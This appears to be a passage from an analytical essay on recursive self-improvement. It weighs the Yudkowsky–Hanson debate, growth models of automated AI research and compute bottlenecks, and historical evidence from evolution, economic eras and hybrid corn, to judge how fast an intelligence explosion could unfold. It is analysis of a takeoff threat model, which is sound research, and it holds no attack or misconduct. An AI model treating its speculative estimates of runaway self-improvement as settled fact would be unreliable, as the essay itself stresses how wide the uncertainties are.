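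This depends on more than k. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasizes the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. With a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the generations in Fermi's reactor must have averaged about a tenth of a second. If an AI had the same k but needed a month for each generation, its rate of improvement would take 96 years to double. It would double in about a year if k were 1.06, and in a month if k were 2. People could follow progress at any of these speeds, so the moderate range is especially narrow only if the generations are very short.

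The value of k also depends on the unit of improvement. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as a logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Suppose a program gains 100 points, then 90, then 81. Measured in points, k is 0.9 and the gains are shrinking. But against an opponent that started at the same strength, the program's odds of winning rise from 1 to 1.78, then 2.99, then 4.76, with each gain about one and a half times the one before. If the point gains keep shrinking by a tenth each round, the odds will eventually level off too, but someone who looked only at the odds would not see this in the first few rounds.

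Hanson wanted a definition of recursion. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, he wrote, nobody knows in advance which systems are recursive. If it means that several factors encourage one another in a loop, some such loops do not accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. He used "adding recursion" to mean taking a process whose progress depends on elapsed time and making its speed depend on the progress so far. The result can even be slower than the original if the returns are poor.

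Hanson objected that a system either has this property or lacks it, so it made no sense to call the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough", as Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had sped up his own work too little to keep the process going. He later proposed changing what a system has already accumulated and seeing how its output changes. For example, if the friend finds $10,000 but still buys only one $100 bond a year, his later income hardly changes, whereas it rises if he always invests half of any money he finds.

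This test is usable, and it works equally well for a laboratory that suddenly gets better tools and for an AI that gets a better memory. But a savings account also passes it, although no mind is redesigning itself. The test measures how strong a feedback loop is, so an AI that rewrites its own thinking could score lower than a company that buys good tools.

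## Why faster chips speed up an AI thinker but not a human one

Engineers design each generation of computer chips on computers that contain the previous one. This hasn't caused an explosion, which suggests that using a tool to improve the tool isn't enough to cause one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explains why by comparing engineers who use computers with engineers whose minds run on them.

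### Two versions of Intel

For decades chips followed a trend called Moore's law, which Yudkowsky took to mean that computing speed doubled every 18 months. A reader had told him that this trend was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, and then computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy their designs. He guessed that neither change would matter much, and that the next doubling might take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. As far as he knew, Intel spent little on its own computing compared with salaries and factories.

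He then supposed that the engineers' minds were software running on the chips they designed. Whenever chips doubled in speed, the engineers would think twice as fast. To keep the case simple, he put everyone else on the chips too, including customers and investors, and gave them robots quick enough to keep up.

Let y be the research time the engineers have experienced, and let R(y) be the speed of the best computers after that much research, with the starting speed set to 1. Human engineers experience one year of research per calendar year, so for them y is the same as calendar time t. Engineers who run on the chips experience time at the speed of the chips, which gives

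dy/dt = R(y)

We cannot tell from the history of chips whether their speed depends on calendar time or research time, because the two have always passed at the same rate for human engineers. Yudkowsky thought research time was the more likely cause, and the equation depends on that assumption.

If R doubles with every 18 months of research, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of research in 9, and the 18 months after that in 4.5:

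18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

This sum assumes that they move to new chips only after each full doubling. If they upgrade continuously, the total is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. Either way, the equation gives infinite speed on a definite date, which is impossible because known physics does not allow infinite calculation in a finite time. In the stepwise version, all the doublings after the tenth would take about a day in total.

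So R must flatten eventually, and Yudkowsky's equation allows for that. Suppose chips can't improve further without ten more years of research. Engineers running 64 times faster than people would finish that research in 57 days. But if chips are already as fast as physics allows, the engineers can't get any faster.

Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them better designed. But it isolates one difference between the simulated engineers and human ones. Giving the simulated engineers chips from six doublings ahead speeds up their progress 64 times, while he expected a similar gift to save the human engineers about a month.

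### The former Intel engineer

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering there, replied that more computing power did speed up progress, and that the relationship was probably "close to linear". A chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed, and engineers find those paths by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them use smaller safety margins. Intel could not easily replace one fast computer with many slow ones, because few people could write the software this required.

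When Yudkowsky asked for a rough number, Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But making transistors smaller also takes physical experiments, which he conservatively assumed the computers would not speed up at all. He therefore expected Intel to use the extra computing for more radical designs rather than to release similar chips hundreds of times as often. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

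Another commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that the test covered only the computers on Intel's own desks. Intel's chips also help the people who write its software and build its equipment, so much of the feedback reaches the company indirectly.

Both objections are good, and Yudkowsky clearly underestimated how much chip design depends on chips. But Jed's account also explains how a very strong feedback loop in one part of a job can coexist with a steady 18-month doubling. If the rest of the job limits the overall speed, a hundredfold gain in simulation does little to increase it.

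### Why a better tool has a capped effect

The rule for such cases is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will help. If a tool makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The result cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. Suppose that a generation of chips takes 18 months, with 6 months of simulation, then 8 months of human thinking, then 4 months in the factory. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the chips become 100 times faster.

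| What the faster chips speed up | Months per generation | Speedup | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 12.06 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Simulation and thinking | 4.14 | 4.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Everything, including the factory | 0.18 | 100 times | None |

Human engineers are in the top row, engineers who run on their own chips are in the middle row, and the equation dy/dt = R(y) describes only the bottom row. Even a small fixed delay prevents the engineers' speed from ever becoming infinite. If every doubling includes one month in the factory that nobody can shorten, the doublings take 18, 9.5, 5.25 months and so on, approaching one month. The engineers would still eventually double their speed nearly every month.

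The cap on the time faster computers can save doesn't limit the time slower ones can add. If computers were 100 times slower, the 6 months of simulation would take 50 years. Engineers would adapt by simulating less or buying more machines, as Yudkowsky said. But his guess that they would lose only a month depends entirely on how well they could adapt.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Economists have since supplied many of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2017 derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Better technology cannot produce more human researchers on demand, so they limit progress just as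 the 8 months of thinking do in the chip example. AI research, however, can produce AI researchers, so each advance can supply more or better researchers for the next.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that older technologies such as chips had feedback loops too. They think AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it can take over.

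The share of the work that people still do limits the speedup. If people do 10% of it and AI does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 10 times. At 1%, the cap is 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a growth model in which better technology both gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share stops shrinking, getting more AI research out of each chip soon stops helping.

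### When research produces the researchers

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation for how quickly a given amount of effort produces new ideas. Chan and colleagues use this one:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much its developers can get out of a fixed amount of compute. E is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. When it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

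growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Many industries have sustained steady progress only by hiring more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

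growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r, so growth speeds up when r is greater than 1. This model is the Intel equation with diminishing returns added, and r is the multiplication factor k counted in doublings. If research effort doubles, the software eventually gains r extra doublings, and each of those doubles the effort again.

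Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. They concluded that efficiency is probably growing faster than the research effort needed to sustain that growth, which would put r above 1.

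*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Chan and colleagues report central values from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% intervals are very wide. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and the intervals for two of the three fields extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill describe their measures of effort and progress as very imperfect. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

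Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which would make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than it is today.

The exact figure is doubtful. If the same calculation continues, all the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit into about two more months, so the model breaks down much as the Intel equation does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models have been checked only against growth of a few percent a year. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

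The estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train an AI, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. And they come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what would happen after full automation. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These results don't independently support Eth and Davidson, because both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, as Davidson and Houlden say.

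### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have no more compute for experiments than a thousand would. They might make up for it by choosing their experiments better, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, adding labor can keep increasing research effort without more chips, but if σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling.

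The table shows how research effort grows when only labor increases, assuming labor and compute start out equally important. The last column gives the condition for accelerating progress once AI does the research.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with 10,000 times the labor | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times | β is below 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | Half of λ exceeds β |
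| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | λ exceeds β |

When σ is 0.5, the formula for research effort is exactly Amdahl's law. Progress can then accelerate only if β is below 0, which means discoveries get easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, they collected figures on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The data gave a σ of 2.58, high enough to permit an explosion.

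Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

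So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the threshold. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this could make the −0.10 "badly wrong", because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies 25%.

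Eth and Davidson see a way around the bottleneck. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so AI researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu argue in a footnote that this gain disappears if developers use the algorithms to train more capable models and experiments have to keep up with those models. This seems right, but only if both conditions hold.

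Researchers could run far more experiments if they learned to predict large models from experiments a thousandth of the size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain does not change the conditions for an explosion, so researchers would have to keep getting better at these predictions to escape the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small experiments already work and that more research could plausibly find better ones. They consider the evidence on compute mixed.

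### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient has raised that score by roughly 6.5 points. They also assumed that 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year.

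Suppose one extra point of ability raises research effort by a small fraction x. Algorithms then improve by the same fraction, which adds about 6.5x points. The loop sustains itself if this gain is larger than the original point, so x must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9%. This makes k, as used in the earlier sections, about 0.56, so each point of progress from other sources leads to about 2.3 points in total before the boost dies out.

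Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. They also expect each new point to add more than the last, so an average over 16 points may understate the loop's current strength.

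### Flatline or blow up

Over unlimited time, the growth model matches Yudkowsky's claim in *Hard Takeoff* that self-improvement should "either flatline or blow up". Growth stays steady only if r is exactly 1.

The range of moderate outcomes is much wider over any particular stretch of progress. The next table starts from the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues used and sets β to 1.

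| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve about 1,000 times | Time to improve about 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 28 years | 926 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 5.2 years | 15.7 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

With an r of 0.9, progress slows from the beginning, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in about five years, which few people would call a flatline. An r of 1.1 eventually leads to an explosion, but after two doublings it is less than three weeks ahead of an r of 0.9. Yudkowsky's description fits well at 1.4, because the second thousandfold improvement takes only about a month. The existing estimates cover this whole range, so we can't tell from them whether the pace would be moderate.

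r will not stay constant either. Chan and colleagues point out that it must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" before then, because AI will be better at improving some parts of its software than others. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it reduces the compute for that process to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. This is a third possibility besides flatlining and blowing up, and it could happen many times.

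Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that large runs can last three months or more. Developers could shorten them with better algorithms, or keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much time either method can save.

Most of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, because new chips arrive much more slowly than better software. In practice, AI companies use their revenue and investors' money to buy more chips. These can run more AI researchers and experiments, which relieves the compute bottleneck, but only as fast as factories can supply the chips.

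## What the history of life and humanity shows

Growth models can show what would follow if research improved the researchers, but not how large the improvement will be. History offers a different kind of evidence, because the optimizer itself has changed a few times. If such changes matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks, progress should have sped up when they happened.

### Transitions that changed how selection works

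In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. Some lineages did anyway, and they suggested that this happened through a series of changes in how life stores and transmits information. The table lists their eight transitions, as reproduced in *Early evolution without a tree of life*. The last column gives a rough judgment of whether each transition changed how selection itself works.

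| Transition | What was new | Did it change how selection works? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules in compartments | Molecules that survive or die together | Arguably |
| Chromosomes | Linked genes that copy as a set | Yes |
| DNA and proteins, in place of RNA alone | One chemical stores information and another does the work | Yes |
| Eukaryotes, which are cells with a nucleus | Room for many more genes | Partly |
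| Sex | Offspring that mix two parents' genes | Yes, the clearest case |
| Multicellular bodies | Cells with the same genes but different jobs | Mostly not |
| Colonies, such as those of ants | Members that work but don't breed | Mostly not |
| Human societies | Language | Yes, if passing on knowledge counts as inheritance |

Yudkowsky sorted several of these during his debate with Hanson. DNA copied information more accurately, so genomes could hold more of it. Multicellular bodies allowed a huge range of new designs, but mutation and selection worked as before. He found cells harder to place and called the answer a matter of taste. Cells are a hard case because one reason for counting them also applies to bodies. Selection can favor or reject a cell's molecules as a set, and it does the same with a body's cells.

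Sex, Yudkowsky's best example, is no longer a separate entry on the list of major transitions. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, made it part of the origin of eukaryotes, because mating pairs never became the building blocks of a larger organism, as single cells did. Critics had complained that the original eight transitions lacked a common theme, and *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) describes how biologists shifted their attention to how independent organisms merge into larger ones. Such mergers are a different matter from changes in the optimizer, so the list supports Yudkowsky less than he suggested when he noted that biologists organize the history of life around these transitions.

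He had a good explanation for why changes to selection are so rare. Natural selection cannot plan, so a change that would speed up evolution over the next thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so. Chromosomes may be an example of a change that helped quickly. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), they could have spread just because they kept useful combinations of genes together in the same offspring. It was only later that they allowed organisms to evolve networks of genes that separate molecules could never have supported.

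### Evolving yeast with and without sex

In a population without sex, two helpful mutations that arise in different cells compete, and one will be lost unless a single lineage happens to acquire both. When a helpful mutation spreads, any harmful ones in the same genome spread with it. Sex can solve both problems by combining helpful mutations and separating them from harmful ones.

McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, tested this with baker's yeast, which can reproduce sexually or asexually. They started six sexual and twelve asexual populations, each from a single clone and with an effective size of about 100,000 cells, and let them evolve for about 1,000 generations. They made the sexual populations mate every 90 generations, 11 times in all, and kept conditions for the asexual ones as similar as they could. Each sexual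 population had two halves that grew separately between matings, which might have been an advantage in itself. To check, the researchers also evolved pairs of asexual populations that mixed every 90 generations without exchanging genes, and found that these adapted no faster than unmixed ones.

The sexual populations adapted significantly faster. To find out why, the team sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and tracked an average of 44 new mutations per population. In the asexual populations, mutations that altered a protein were about as likely to take over as mutations that did not, so selection distinguished poorly between them. Some clearly harmful mutations took over because they shared a genome with a helpful one. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations took over, nearly all of them altered a protein, and the team found no harmful ones among them.

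This is the cleanest evidence available that changing an optimizer can speed it up. It also fits the wider literature. *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?* (Melián, Alonso and colleagues, 2012) reports that most studies find faster evolution with sex, although some find the opposite. But the experimenters set the procedure for mating, so the yeast could not improve it. The yeast got a better way of searching once, much as the friend with the single bond got a higher income once, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if each improvement to the search led to another.

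### Hanson's test

In June 2008 Hanson turned Yudkowsky's idea into a prediction about history. The largest accelerations should have come when the two new kinds of optimizer appeared, natural selection and human brains that share a culture. Improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have produced much smaller accelerations. Ordinary inventions should have mattered less still, even those that made many others possible.

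Hanson first compared this ranking with one source's list of the most dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, chains of bacteria-like cells at 3.5 billion, single-celled eukaryotes at 1.8 billion, sexual eukaryotes at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. He counted perhaps two of the five as improvements to selection and none as a new optimizer. He found the beginning of human culture not remotely as noticeable as these events. He allowed that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match, and concluded only that the record did not strongly support Yudkowsky.

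Eukaryotes complicate this result. Yudkowsky dismissed their arrival with "Meh, so what", but Szathmáry calls the gap between them and simpler cells the biggest known discontinuity in evolution, and thinks sex probably began at about the same time. If so, the biggest jump in the history of cells coincided with the clearest change in how selection works, as Yudkowsky's theory would predict. However, Szathmáry also reports a growing consensus that eukaryotes became so complex because of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. With more energy available for each gene, cells could support more genes, which allowed more trial and error. On that account, evolution's search got more resources, and any improvement in its method was secondary.

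Hanson had better data on humans. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) had modeled the past two million years as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. For the period before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains. He fitted two models to the human data. The simpler one adds the eras together as if they did not affect one another, while the one he preferred lets an old way of life help or compete with a new one.

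| What grew | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, preferred model | Speedup over the previous era, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | Not applicable |
| Economy of hunters | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Economy of farmers | 860 years | 909 years | 246 times |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | Not needed | Not applicable |
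| Industrial economy | 15 years | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The three accelerations are about the same size in the preferred model, but Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the first, when humans appeared, should have been much larger than the others. Hanson also doubted that writing explained the growth that came with farming, or that scientific thinking had caused the shift to industry. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without accomplishing much, so he guessed that industry grew out of networks of specialists, which needed a large, dense economy. His growth paper offers some support for this guess. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

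The test is weaker than the table makes it look. Economists have direct estimates of world output for only the last century or two, and infer the rest from population. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population figures, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two points imply a doubling every 221,000 years, which accounts for nearly all of his result for the hunting era. His preferred model also has the industrial era overtaking the farming era in 2020, when the world economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. Actual growth was closer to 3% a year, which doubles the economy in about 23 years.

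Yudkowsky's theory depends on the size of the first acceleration, which is the most important comparison but also the least reliable. Hanson calculated it by comparing brains with economies, which he said were not directly comparable. If he had used the number of animals instead, he might have found almost no growth before humans and therefore an enormous speedup.

Dividing history into eras is also a choice. Hanson tried a single curve of ever-faster growth, but it fitted the data worse and reached infinity in 2004. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a commenter who had built his own elaborate growth model wrote that the data are so bad that mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

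### Growth in output and the speed of design

Yudkowsky said that Hanson had overinterpreted him and that he had not thought of deriving such a prediction. His main reply was that better designs need not produce more of anything. He imagined a new type of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. It will replace the old type, but if the supply of prey stays the same, there will be about 9% fewer wolves. Better weapons can likewise spread through human societies without increasing the population. He would measure how fast evolution produces new designs by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, and he said he would be surprised if sex had no effect on that.

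The yeast experiment, published eight years later, measured something very close to this, and the result favored Yudkowsky's view. But nobody can run the same experiment on the invention of farming or on the first humans.

He also denied believing that an innovation matters in proportion to how deeply it changes the optimizer. In his account, the speed of progress depends on how many good designs are close to existing ones, the resources available to search for them, and how efficiently the optimizer uses those resources. An invention can transform the world without changing the optimizer if it makes enough new designs possible, as animal bodies did. Changes to the optimizer are rare, so most of history consists of inventions like these.

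This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Hanson's account of industry is an example. A network of specialists doesn't change anyone's brain, so it looks like a better tool. But if civilization as a whole is what searches, the network changes how civilization searches, and Yudkowsky could count industry as a success for his theory.

Hanson asked, if past accelerations had no connection with changes to the optimizer, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?" He added that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, Yudkowsky needed other data to justify his confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence he needed depended on how much he wanted to predict. Predicting the doubling time of the next era would require a close fit to the data, but he wanted to settle only easy questions, such as whether to expect fossil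 rabbits in rocks older than the first animals.

Yudkowsky was right that output is a poor measure of design, but Hanson made the stronger argument in this last exchange. It isn't obvious that an AI would improve either very slowly or very fast, whereas it is obvious that there were no rabbits before there were animals. Hanson also expected growth to speed up. If the next era speeds it up as much as the earlier ones did, his preferred model has the world economy doubling every one to three weeks. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected this of the whole economy rather than of a single AI.

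### Better brains or accumulated culture

The rise of humans is the closest historical parallel to an improving AI, because what improved was a mind. Yudkowsky uses it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to argue that better minds do not become steadily harder to build. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So he expects progress to accelerate once the process that builds minds is improving too.

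Yudkowsky's argument about brain size is more careful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain would then shrink, and the body would use the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So each improvement in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as people may buy more lighting when bulbs become efficient. This counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware, though Yudkowsky admits that it doesn't show how large the gains were.

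Yudkowsky raises another weakness in the argument from steady progress. Selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over this period, and steady progress under increasing pressure can be a sign of diminishing returns, as in the industries that maintain their pace only by hiring more researchers. He believes his conclusion survives a fuller analysis, but he calls the simple version "incredibly oversimplified".

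It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual brains. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported giving a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from demonstrations, communicating and working out what others intended. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws a similar lesson from European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked the knowledge those people had built up over generations.

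Szathmáry likewise credits language with making open-ended cultural evolution possible, and says culture is "where the main action is going on". Hanson suggested in the debate that humans are so far ahead of other animals mainly because useful discoveries almost never spread from one species to another. On that view, a company or country with a better AI would have a much smaller lead over its rivals, because they could copy the AI.

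But culture needs a brain that can use it. Yudkowsky argues that even if people could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees, the animals would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The children in Herrmann's tests support this view, since they had barely begun their education and were already much better than chimpanzees at learning from others. Henrich himself argues that culture and genes shaped each other, with accumulated knowledge favoring brains that were good at acquiring more of it. It is therefore hard to credit human success to either one alone.

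For predicting AI, it is more useful to ask whether the gain can happen again. When a cat dies, everything it learned is lost, whereas a person can pass on what she knows. If human success came mostly from crossing that threshold, a smarter mind cannot cross it again. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly past it, since they teach one another slowly and imperfectly, while AIs could copy entire skills. But he adds that going from no transfer of knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and he leaves the question open.

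In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to using the difference between humans and chimpanzees to predict sudden jumps in AI. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but enormously different powers, so some people conclude that a small improvement to an AI could also make it suddenly far more powerful. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were bad at developing technology and accumulating culture because evolution was not selecting them for either. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they are less likely to miss such a large and easy improvement.

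This is a strong reply to the claim about a sudden jump, as long as developers know which abilities to aim for. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument about brain size, which concerns whether improvements kept bringing benefits rather than whether they arrived all at once.

### How much a handful of cases can show

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against three accelerations in human history. The theory seemed to require the first to be by far the largest, but the first had a one in three chance of being the largest anyway. So the test could not have given the theory much support, and the theory's failure to pass it counts only against the claim that changes to the optimizer always matter most. Hanson accepted that such changes are probably more powerful on average, other things being equal.

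Several things changed at once in each of these events. Eukaryotes got sex and more energy, and humans got larger brains, language and eventually much larger populations. McDonald and colleagues could isolate the effect of sex in yeast, but nobody can rerun these events with only one of the changes. The sample is also biased, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. If intelligence had failed to evolve on Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so our existence may make the evolution of human minds look easier than it usually is.

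The historical cases also don't include recursive self-improvement, the process in dispute. Sex and larger brains changed how the search for better designs worked, but no organism designed them for that purpose and then used the improved search to design the next change. Yudkowsky treats this as a reason to expect something more dramatic from AI, but it is equally a reason to doubt that we can learn from history how strong recursive self-improvement would be.

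## Measured effects of inventing better ways to invent

Some inventions make inventing easier without changing anyone's brain, which makes them a better test of tool improvement than the rise of humans. If better tools alone could cause runaway progress, we should see it first with these inventions. Economists have measured the effects of several of them.

### Hybrid corn

Farmers once improved their corn by saving seed from the best ears. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) describes the method that replaced this one. Breeders fertilize a corn plant with its own pollen, keep the best offspring, and repeat for at least four years. The resulting "inbred lines" are weak and yield little. But when breeders cross two unrelated lines, the vigor returns, and some of the crosses are much better than ordinary corn.

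G. H. Shull proposed this in 1908, but the crossed seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred plants, so it was scarce and expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones suggested the double cross, in which breeders cross line A with line B and line C with line D, then cross the two vigorous hybrids to produce the seed that farmers buy.

A hybrid that suits Iowa's growing season may not suit Alabama's, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. For this reason Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940. In parts of Alabama and Georgia, the share did not reach 10% until after 1948.

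Almost everywhere, the share of land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve. If P is the share, K is its eventual ceiling and b measures how quickly farmers switch, then

dP/dt = b × P × (1 − P/K)

Growth is nearly exponential when P is small, peaks when P reaches half the ceiling, and then slows to zero. When b is 1, hybrids go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in about four years. Profit explained much of the difference between regions. Seed companies entered the biggest markets first, and farmers switched fastest where they had the most to gain.

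Hybrid corn yielded about 15 to 20% more than the old varieties, according to Griliches (1960) in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. In 1958 he had estimated that hybrid corn research returned 40% a year to society, as Diamond (2004) reports in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*. *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* points out that Griliches himself doubted that this kind of rate was a useful measure. The estimate is also for a famous success, and society paid for failed research too. *The political economy of hybrid corn* objects that farmers were also adopting fertilizer, machinery and crop rotation, and that agricultural scientists gave hybrids most of the credit for the combined effect.

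Even if the 40% is right, the feedback was weak, because better corn did not improve the method used to breed it. A larger harvest did not help a breeder produce the next inbred line any sooner, and each line still took four years or more.

### Printing presses and cell collections

Nobody knows how much corn the same farms would have grown without hybrids. Other studies deal with this by comparing people who got a new tool with similar people who did not.

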